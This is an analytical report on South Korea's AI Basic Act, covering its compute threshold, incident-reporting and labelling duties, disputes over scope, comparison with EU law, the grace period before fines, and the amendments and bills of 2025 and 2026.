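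The threshold is a total for the whole of training, not a speed. A common estimate multiplies the number of parameters (the adjustable values inside a model) by the number of training tokens (the fragments of text or other data it learns from), and then by six. Each token takes about two operations per parameter to process and four more to work out how the parameters should change. For a model with a trillion parameters and 15 trillion tokens:

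6 × 10^12 × 1.5 × 10^13 = 9 × 10^25

This model falls 10% short of the threshold, but would exceed it with 17 trillion tokens. Many large models use only some of their parameters for each token, and the estimate counts only those, so a very big model can still be well below the threshold.

Under a draft notice that BSA commented on in August 2026, the training total would include computation used for data preparation and fine-tuning (further training that adapts a finished model). Operators could leave out computation that made no "substantial contribution" to the model's abilities. The model above would reach the threshold with another 10^25 operations of fine-tuning, about a ninth of what it had already used.

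BSA objects that a company fine-tuning another developer's model could push it past the threshold of 10^26 operations and take on every duty under Article 32, despite knowing little about the original training. The objection is fair in principle, but adding 10^25 operations would require an enormous budget, and ordinary adaptation for a customer would rarely take a model over the threshold unless it was already very close.

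The bigger problem is that the threshold measures how much computation was used to train a model, not what the model can do. As training becomes more efficient, developers can reach the same abilities with less computation, so a fixed threshold will tend to miss a growing number of capable models. IAPP expects very few models ever to meet the criteria. The threshold is easy to check and hard to dispute, which has some value for a regulator, but it is too narrow to be the only test for whether Article 32 applies.

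The ministry does not appear to have named any model that Article 32 covers. Asia Business Daily reported in September 2025 that no Korean or foreign model met the standard, though the government expected some to meet it soon. Outsiders cannot easily check whether a model meets it, because companies seldom publish their training compute.

An operator with a covered model must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the model's life. It must also have a system for monitoring and responding to safety incidents, and submit the results to the ministry. The draft notice would also require a notification within 24 hours of learning of an incident, an account of the initial response within seven days of that, and a final report within fifteen days.

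BSA considers the deadlines too short and the definition of an incident too loose, since it includes infringements of basic rights, which under the Korean constitution include privacy, property and freedom of occupation. The objection to the definition is stronger, because a company can send a short notice in a day if it knows what counts as an incident, but it may struggle to decide whether a chatbot's wrong answer has infringed constitutional rights.

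### The dispute over scope

Civil society's main complaint is that the Act exempts hospitals and companies that use AI directly. In an interview by 김 (2026), *'영향받는 자'의 권리*, Jang Yeo-kyung of a Korean institute for digital rights calls this exemption the Act's biggest problem. Jang wants patients and job applicants to have the right to learn whether a company trained AI on their data, to opt out, and to get explanations of decisions about them. Jang also wants affected people to take part in impact assessments, with the National Human Rights Commission involved.

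The list of fields also has gaps. It covers schools but not universities, and biometric identification by the police but not by a shop or an employer. Whether it covers insurance or dismissals depends on how broadly one reads "such as" in the item on hiring and loans. Yoon Young-chan's 2021 bill explicitly listed staff evaluation and border control, but the enacted list leaves border control to the general item on decisions by public bodies.

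Industry also finds the roles vague but wants a different remedy. CCIA asked the ministry to separate the duties of developers and deployers more clearly and to define users as the people who end up receiving an AI product, so that companies that build AI into their own services would not count as users. This would help with the vendor's customers in some cases, but it would not give rights to a job applicant, who may never receive the product.

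The Washington think tank ITIF objects to the Act's whole approach, arguing in *One Law Sets South Korea's AI Policy* (2025) that the authorities should test whether AI systems achieve the desired outcomes instead of having companies fill in forms. In the Korean edition, ITIF criticises the broad definition of AI and describes the compute threshold, the labels and the high-impact category as administrative burdens that add little real accountability. BSA (2025) went further and asked the ministry to suspend the obligations on businesses.

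The sample file is some evidence for ITIF's view. It takes more than twenty pages to document one hiring tool, and most questions on the accompanying checklist are about whether a company has a procedure. A vendor could answer "yes" to every question and still sell a tool that favours men. But testing outcomes would not make the rules lighter. Somebody would have to decide how much unfairness is acceptable and then test for it, and a vendor would probably find a failed test more troublesome than a long form. ITIF's proposal therefore fits Jang's aims better than it fits BSA's.

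The ministry has responded to industry by keeping the burden small. When it presented the draft decree in September 2025, it promised "minimum necessary regulation" and a period of guidance before any fines, according to Asia Business Daily's *AI Basic Act Enforcement Decree Focuses on Flexibility and Promotion*. The decree lets deployers rely on a developer's measures so that the two companies do not duplicate work. For the compute threshold, the ministry pointed to the American figure of 10^26.

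These are sensible concessions on paperwork, but they do not answer Jang's objection. The guideline's procedures for explanation and review come closest, but companies are free to ignore them. In *한국 인공지능기본법의 내용과 사회보장제도 내 한계*, written for a state research institute on welfare policy, 양 (2025) argues that the Act mixes European rights protection with American industrial promotion and leans towards promotion, which seems right about its treatment of affected people.

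### The same questions under EU law

The EU's AI Act would treat the employer in the hiring case as a deployer, which it defines as an organisation that uses AI in its work, whether or not it offers AI to others. The employer would have to monitor the system, keep its logs for at least six months, and explain the decision if the applicant asked. The EU's list of high-risk uses also covers universities, the management of existing staff, and asylum and border control. The EU bans some practices outright, which the Assembly declined to do.

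The EU's threshold for large models is 10^25 operations, a tenth of South Korea's. Training the model with a trillion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes nine times that many. The EU presumes that a model above the threshold poses a systemic risk, and the European Commission can also designate a model below it, so the systemic-risk rules can cover a capable model that needed little compute. Providers of smaller general-purpose models also have documentation and copyright duties, which have no equivalent in the Korean Act.

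South Korea's rules for high-impact AI took effect in January 2026, before most of the EU's rules for high-risk AI. The EU had planned to apply most of these from August 2026, but *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (Prabhakar, R S et al., 2026) notes that Regulation 2026/1744 has since revised the schedule for several of them. The EU moved first on bans, which have applied since February 2025, and on general-purpose models, whose makers have had duties since 2 August 2025. Simmons & Simmons' *AI View* (2026) mentions reports that the EU's AI Office has already begun to use its enforcement powers.

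## Enforcement, oversight and amendment in 2025 and 2026

The start date of the Korean rules was disputed for much of 2025. In April, Hwang Jung-a, a Democrat who had sponsored one of the nineteen bills behind the AI Basic Act, proposed postponing Articles 31 to 35 by three years, to January 2029. These articles cover notice and labelling duties, safety duties for high-performance AI, and high-impact AI. MLex's *Lawmakers propose delaying regulation measures in South Korea AI law* (2025) reports her argument that premature regulation could deprive the country of its chance to become an AI power.

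Her bill did not change Article 36, which requires large foreign companies to appoint a representative in South Korea. They would therefore have needed a representative three years before most of the duties that the representative helps with took effect.

### The campaign for a delay

Industry had asked for a postponement two months earlier, at a committee hearing on 25 February. Park Seong-ho, chairman of the Korea Internet Corporations Association, wanted the Act's support for industry to start first and the regulatory duties to follow after two or three years. He argued that South Korea would be the first country to apply such rules in full. The EU's timetable supported his argument, since its rules for high-risk AI were still more than a year away.

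Park also worried about the power to investigate. As Asia Economy reported, officials could go to a company's offices on the basis of a complaint alone, so a competitor might file a false one. The science ministry had said it would use the power as little as possible.

Yoo Sang-im, then science minister, told the same hearing that South Korea was 1.3 years behind the United States in AI technology, compared with 1.0 years for Europe and 0.9 for China. These figures came from a March 2024 survey, before the EU's AI law, the strictest at the time, took effect. They therefore prove little about regulation either way, and Europe's smaller gap is only weak evidence against the case for delay.

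Civil society groups already thought the duties too weak, and a delay would have left patients and job applicants without even the protection those duties offered until 2029. The National Human Rights Commission also warned that the enforcement decree's vague wording would create gaps and loopholes.

The Act's start date did not change, probably because the government found an easier way to give companies time. Hwang's bill needed four votes before 22 January 2026, whereas the ministry only had to promise not to issue fines temporarily. The Stimson Center describes this grace period as a response to the calls for delay and to Europe's postponements. The Assembly amended the Act three weeks before it took effect but kept the same start date.

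### A year without fines

The ministry had planned to publish a draft decree by the end of June 2025 but released it only on 8 September. On 12 November it opened a revised draft to 40 days of public comment, which ended a month before the Act took effect. In December, when the decree was not yet final, Startup Alliance surveyed 101 Korean AI start-ups, and 98% said they did not feel ready to comply.

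The November draft came with a grace period of at least a year, so the ministry will not impose fines before 22 January 2027. The duties apply in the meantime. The ministry also said it would open fact-finding investigations during this period only in exceptional cases, such as deaths or serious human rights violations.

The Assembly doesn't vote on enforcement decrees. If the committee dislikes one, it can question the minister or amend the Act. By leaving so many thresholds and procedures to the decree in 2024, the committee gave up much of its influence over how strict the law would be.

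The maximum fine is still 30 million won, and only three violations carry a fine. The Stimson Center counts four because it includes leaks by members of the national AI committee, but those are crimes unrelated to companies' duties.

Companies risk little under the Act, as an incident from January 2026 shows. Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI, could turn ordinary photographs of people into sexual images. The Stimson Center writes that the Act would only require xAI to label such images or pay a fine. But xAI would first have had to disobey a ministry order to be fined, and the ministry had suspended fines.

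The EU's highest fixed fine, 35 million euros, is about two thousand times the Korean maximum, but it applies to banned practices, and the Korean Act does not ban any practices. For breaches of the EU's high-risk rules, the highest fixed fine is 15 million euros, more than 800 times the Korean maximum.

The Stimson Center recommends higher penalties and a phased timetable instead of a longer grace period. The timetable is more urgent because companies can plan for each duty if they know when it becomes enforceable. A grace period of "at least a year" gives them a reason to wait for an extension.

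### Foreign companies and American pressure

The Act also covers foreign companies that serve the Korean market, and Financial News' *Ten Days Before the Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that they must designate a local representative. This applies to companies with no address or office in South Korea that pass any one of three thresholds in the decree:

- total revenue of at least 1 trillion won in the previous year
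- revenue from AI services of at least 10 billion won
- an average of at least a million users a day in South Korea

The representative submits safety results to the ministry, applies for rulings on whether a product is high-impact, and helps the company carry out its duties for high-impact AI. If the representative breaks the rules, the company is responsible.

The thresholds apply regardless of nationality, but the biggest foreign AI services in South Korea are American, so most of the burden, which is light, falls on American companies. South Korea has had a similar requirement for large foreign online services since 2019, and the ministry would struggle to serve an order on a company abroad that had no local representative.

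American pressure on Korean digital policy has mainly concerned laws other than the AI Basic Act. At the February hearing, Park warned that the competition authority's plans to regulate online platforms could provoke American tariffs. In a joint fact sheet of 14 November 2025, South Korea promised that American companies would not face discrimination or unnecessary barriers in digital regulation. The fact sheet mentions network fees and platform rules but not the AI Basic Act.

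American groups have nonetheless lobbied against parts of the Act. BSA and CCIA complained about definitions and deadlines. ITIF objected to rules that give priority to small and medium-sized companies, which it thinks could keep Korean AI companies from reaching a competitive size. It asked the Assembly to amend the Act rather than leave the problems to the ministry's detailed rules. The ministry's main concession, the grace period, helps American companies as much as Korean ones.

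### What companies still ask

By September 2026 the ministry's support desk had received 461 online queries about the Act. Of these, 212 were about notices and labels and 117 were about whether a system was high-impact (조, 2026, *AI기본법 곳곳 '해석 공백'…워터마크·고영향AI 혼선 여전*).

Many of the questions about labels concern invisible watermarks. The ministry's guideline lets companies use them, but those that do must also tell users at least once, in text or speech, that AI made the content. Critics say this requirement makes invisible watermarks almost useless in practice, though the notice is the only part that users can see or hear.

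The ministry has begun revising its guidelines on high-impact AI. It aims to finish in January 2027 and promises to do so by the middle of that year, according to 서울신문's *[단독] “AI 늦출 여유 없다”…정부, 고영향 AI 기준 내년 상반기 구체화* (2026). The ministry could also start issuing fines that January, when the grace period is due to end. If the revision is late and the grace period ends on time, companies will risk fines under criteria that the ministry is about to replace. An extension therefore seems likely.

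A clearer guideline would not settle every case, because guidelines do not bind the courts. Seon Ji-won, a law professor at Hanyang University, wants "significant impact" defined in the Act or another binding rule. Kyoungjin Choi, the law professor who had praised the Act's bipartisan support, told Financial News before the Act took effect that "what is worse than strict regulation is unclear regulation". The academic association he heads has sent proposed amendments to the Assembly.

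*어디까지 고영향 AI인가…AI기본법 적용 현장서 혼선* (김, 2026) reports an example that the lawyer Kang Ji-won gave at a seminar on 16 November 2026. A bank builds its own AI and uses it to decide on loans. The bank could argue that it provides customers with loans, not AI, so it is not an AI business operator and doesn't have to tell applicants that AI assessed them. Kang said that the Act's wording permits this reading, but did not say that the reading was correct. No outside vendor would have duties either, so the loan applicant would be worse off than someone applying to an employer that bought its hiring tool from a vendor.

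### The first amendment

The Assembly passed its first amendment to the Act on 30 December 2025. MLex's *First amendment to South Korea's AI Basic Act approved* (2025) reports that the amendment merged nine bills and mostly gave a legal basis to initiatives the government had already announced. The government promulgated it on 20 January 2026 as Act No. 21311, according to the Ministry of Science and ICT (2026).

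Lee Jae-myung, a Democrat, had become president in June 2025 after promising 100 trillion won of investment in AI and free access to AI for the whole population. The amendment wrote the National AI Strategy Committee's new name into the Act and strengthened the body's power to make decisions. Digital Today lists the other main changes:

- a legal basis for a national AI research institute
- a duty on public bodies to give priority consideration to AI products and services when they buy what they need for their work
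- protection for officials who buy or use AI, who no longer have to compensate their institution for losses unless they acted intentionally or with gross negligence
- a fund for AI start-ups, in which members of the public can invest
- help with costs for people on low incomes, and a say in AI policy for groups that find AI hard to use, such as disabled and older people

The changes that needed new rules in the decree, including those on procurement, start-ups and help with costs, took effect on 21 July 2026. The other changes took effect at the same time as the Act.

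The liability exemption for officials is the most questionable item. It removes a fear that may well stop an official from buying a useful system, but it also removes a reason to check the system carefully, just when the law is pushing public bodies to buy more AI. The exemption covers only claims by the official's own institution, so it does not stop a citizen from suing the state over a bad decision.

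None of these changes affects the duties in Articles 31 to 36. The nine bills extended parts of the Act that both parties supported, but companies' and civil society groups' objections to other parts had not yet been answered.

### Training data from public projects

A further amendment requires organisations that create AI training data in government projects to make it available through AI Hub, a public platform. ZDNet Korea's *정부사업으로 만든 AI 데이터 개방 확대…국무회의 통과* (2026) says the ministry has run the platform since 2018, mainly for universities and small companies that cannot gather enough data themselves. At the end of 2025, AI Hub offered 945 datasets from government projects.

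The Cabinet approved the amendment on 13 October 2026, and it takes effect in April 2027, six months after promulgation, according to 연 (2026), in *'AI 데이터의 확보·제공 확대' AI기본법·데이터산업법 개정안 통과*. The Assembly has almost certainly passed the amendment, since the Cabinet approves bills for promulgation after the Assembly passes them, and the ministry has announced a start date and is already preparing the detailed rules.

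Organisations may withhold data to protect trade secrets, personal information, copyright or national security. They decide for themselves whether an exception applies, so a company that wants to keep valuable data from its competitors can probably claim one. The duty will have little effect unless the decree defines the exceptions narrowly.

The amendment gives developers access to state data but does not require them to disclose anything about the data they use themselves. The culture ministry's December 2024 request for a list of the data behind each generative model has still not been met.

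### The bills of summer 2026

Between 22 June and 3 August 2026, members introduced nine more bills to amend the Act. 안 (2026), in *고위험 AI 관리부터 생성물 표시 완화까지…올 1월 시행 'AI기본법' 개정안 10여건*, describes eight of them. One would add children and teenagers to the groups that the state must protect from harm by AI. These are the other seven:

| Sponsor | What the bill would do | Direction |
|---|---|---|
| Kim Hyun (Democratic) | Make companies set limits in advance on what AI agents may do, and manage the risks of connecting them to other systems | Tighter |
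| Chae Hyun-il (Democratic) | Require public bodies to review security, control access and prevent data leaks when they use AI | Tighter |
| Jeon Jong-deok (Progressive) | Count AI that assigns or manages workers as high-impact | Tighter |
| Kim Sung-won (People Power) | Let the state designate and manage models that threaten national security or public safety | Tighter |
| Lee Hoon-ki (Democratic) | State that developers may train AI on data that is not personal | Looser |
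| Kim Woo-young (Democratic) | Exempt simple editing from labelling | Looser |
| Ahn Cheol-soo (People Power) | Divide labelling between developers and the companies that use their models | Mixed |

As in 2024, the parties do not divide neatly into those for and against regulation. Kim Woo-young and Lee Hoon-ki, whose 2024 bills proposed new duties for companies, now want to ease the burden on them.

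Kim Sung-won's bill would fill the largest gap in the Act's safety rules by letting the government designate dangerous models that fall below the compute threshold. The government would also have to test models well enough to defend its designations if companies dispute them.

Jeon's bill would settle whether the high-impact list covers staff management as well as hiring. On its own, it might do little for workers whose employer only uses a vendor's software, because such an employer is arguably not an operator. To help those workers, Jeon would also have to change the definition of "operator".

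Kim Woo-young's exemption covers uses of AI such as correcting colours and generating backgrounds. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Bill amending AI Basic Act including provisions on AI labelling exemptions* (2026), the bill also exempts cultural products. Exempting colour correction is easy to justify, but exempting generated backgrounds is harder because they can place a politician at a meeting she never attended. The exemption should not extend to pictures like that.

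Under Ahn's bill, developers would add a machine-readable mark to content, and the companies offering the service would add a label that people can recognise. This would give the technical work to the companies best able to do it. The bill would also be stricter on service companies, which could no longer use an invisible mark with a single notice.

Lee's principle on training data would help developers who are unsure what they may use. However, copyright law would presumably still apply to material that is not personal data, such as novels, so developers would gain less freedom than the principle alone would give them.

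On 7 August, seven of the nine bills were with the committee and two were still open for public notice. The committee was reviewing the bill to divide labelling duties in late September, when 조 reported on the support desk.

Jung Jun-hwa of the National Assembly Research Service, which advises members on legislation, discussed AI agents at the November seminar. An agent can take many steps in a short time, so a check at the end may come too late to prevent harm, while requiring approval at every step defeats the purpose of using an agent. Jung therefore wants companies to decide beforehand which actions need a person's approval and to keep records that let investigators reconstruct an accident. This proposal supports the idea behind Kim Hyun's bill.

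Jung also finds the Act weak on compensation because it gives too little guidance on how a developer and the company running a service should share liability, for instance when a sound model develops a fault after an update. Existing compensation law and insurance might cover some of this. Jung advised members to assess the social and economic effects of a rule before they legislate, as the research service had urged in 2023.

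### The framework of November 2026

The government wants more order in AI lawmaking. On 6 November 2026 the National AI Strategy Committee adopted a framework for AI legislation (김, 2026, *AI 입법, 기존 법률 개정 우선…국가AI전략위 3차 전체회의서 확정*). In about 29 months, members of the current Assembly had introduced 477 bills that mention AI, nearly five times the monthly rate of the previous Assembly, whose members introduced 170 in four years.

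Under the framework, ministries should amend the AI Basic Act or another existing law before they propose a new one. The government intends to clarify companies' existing duties instead of adding more. The framework allows for quick new legislation if misuse of AI poses a real threat to people's lives, safety or basic rights and existing laws cannot deal with it. It also allows separate laws where speed matters to industry, and gives AI data centres as the example.

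This approach should reduce the risk of contradictory rules from different ministries. It also gives the science committee more influence, because changes to the AI Basic Act go through that committee. The framework guides ministries but does not bind members of the Assembly, who can still introduce any bill they like. Clarifying existing duties also does not help with Kang's bank if a clearer definition confirms that the bank has no duties.

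Defence and national security, which the AI Basic Act exempts, are the main exception to the preference for existing laws. The framework gives priority to considering a separate law for these areas, an option Yoo mentioned in December 2024. Almost two years later, the government has accepted that the gap exists but has not said what limits such a law would place on the military, the intelligence service or the president.
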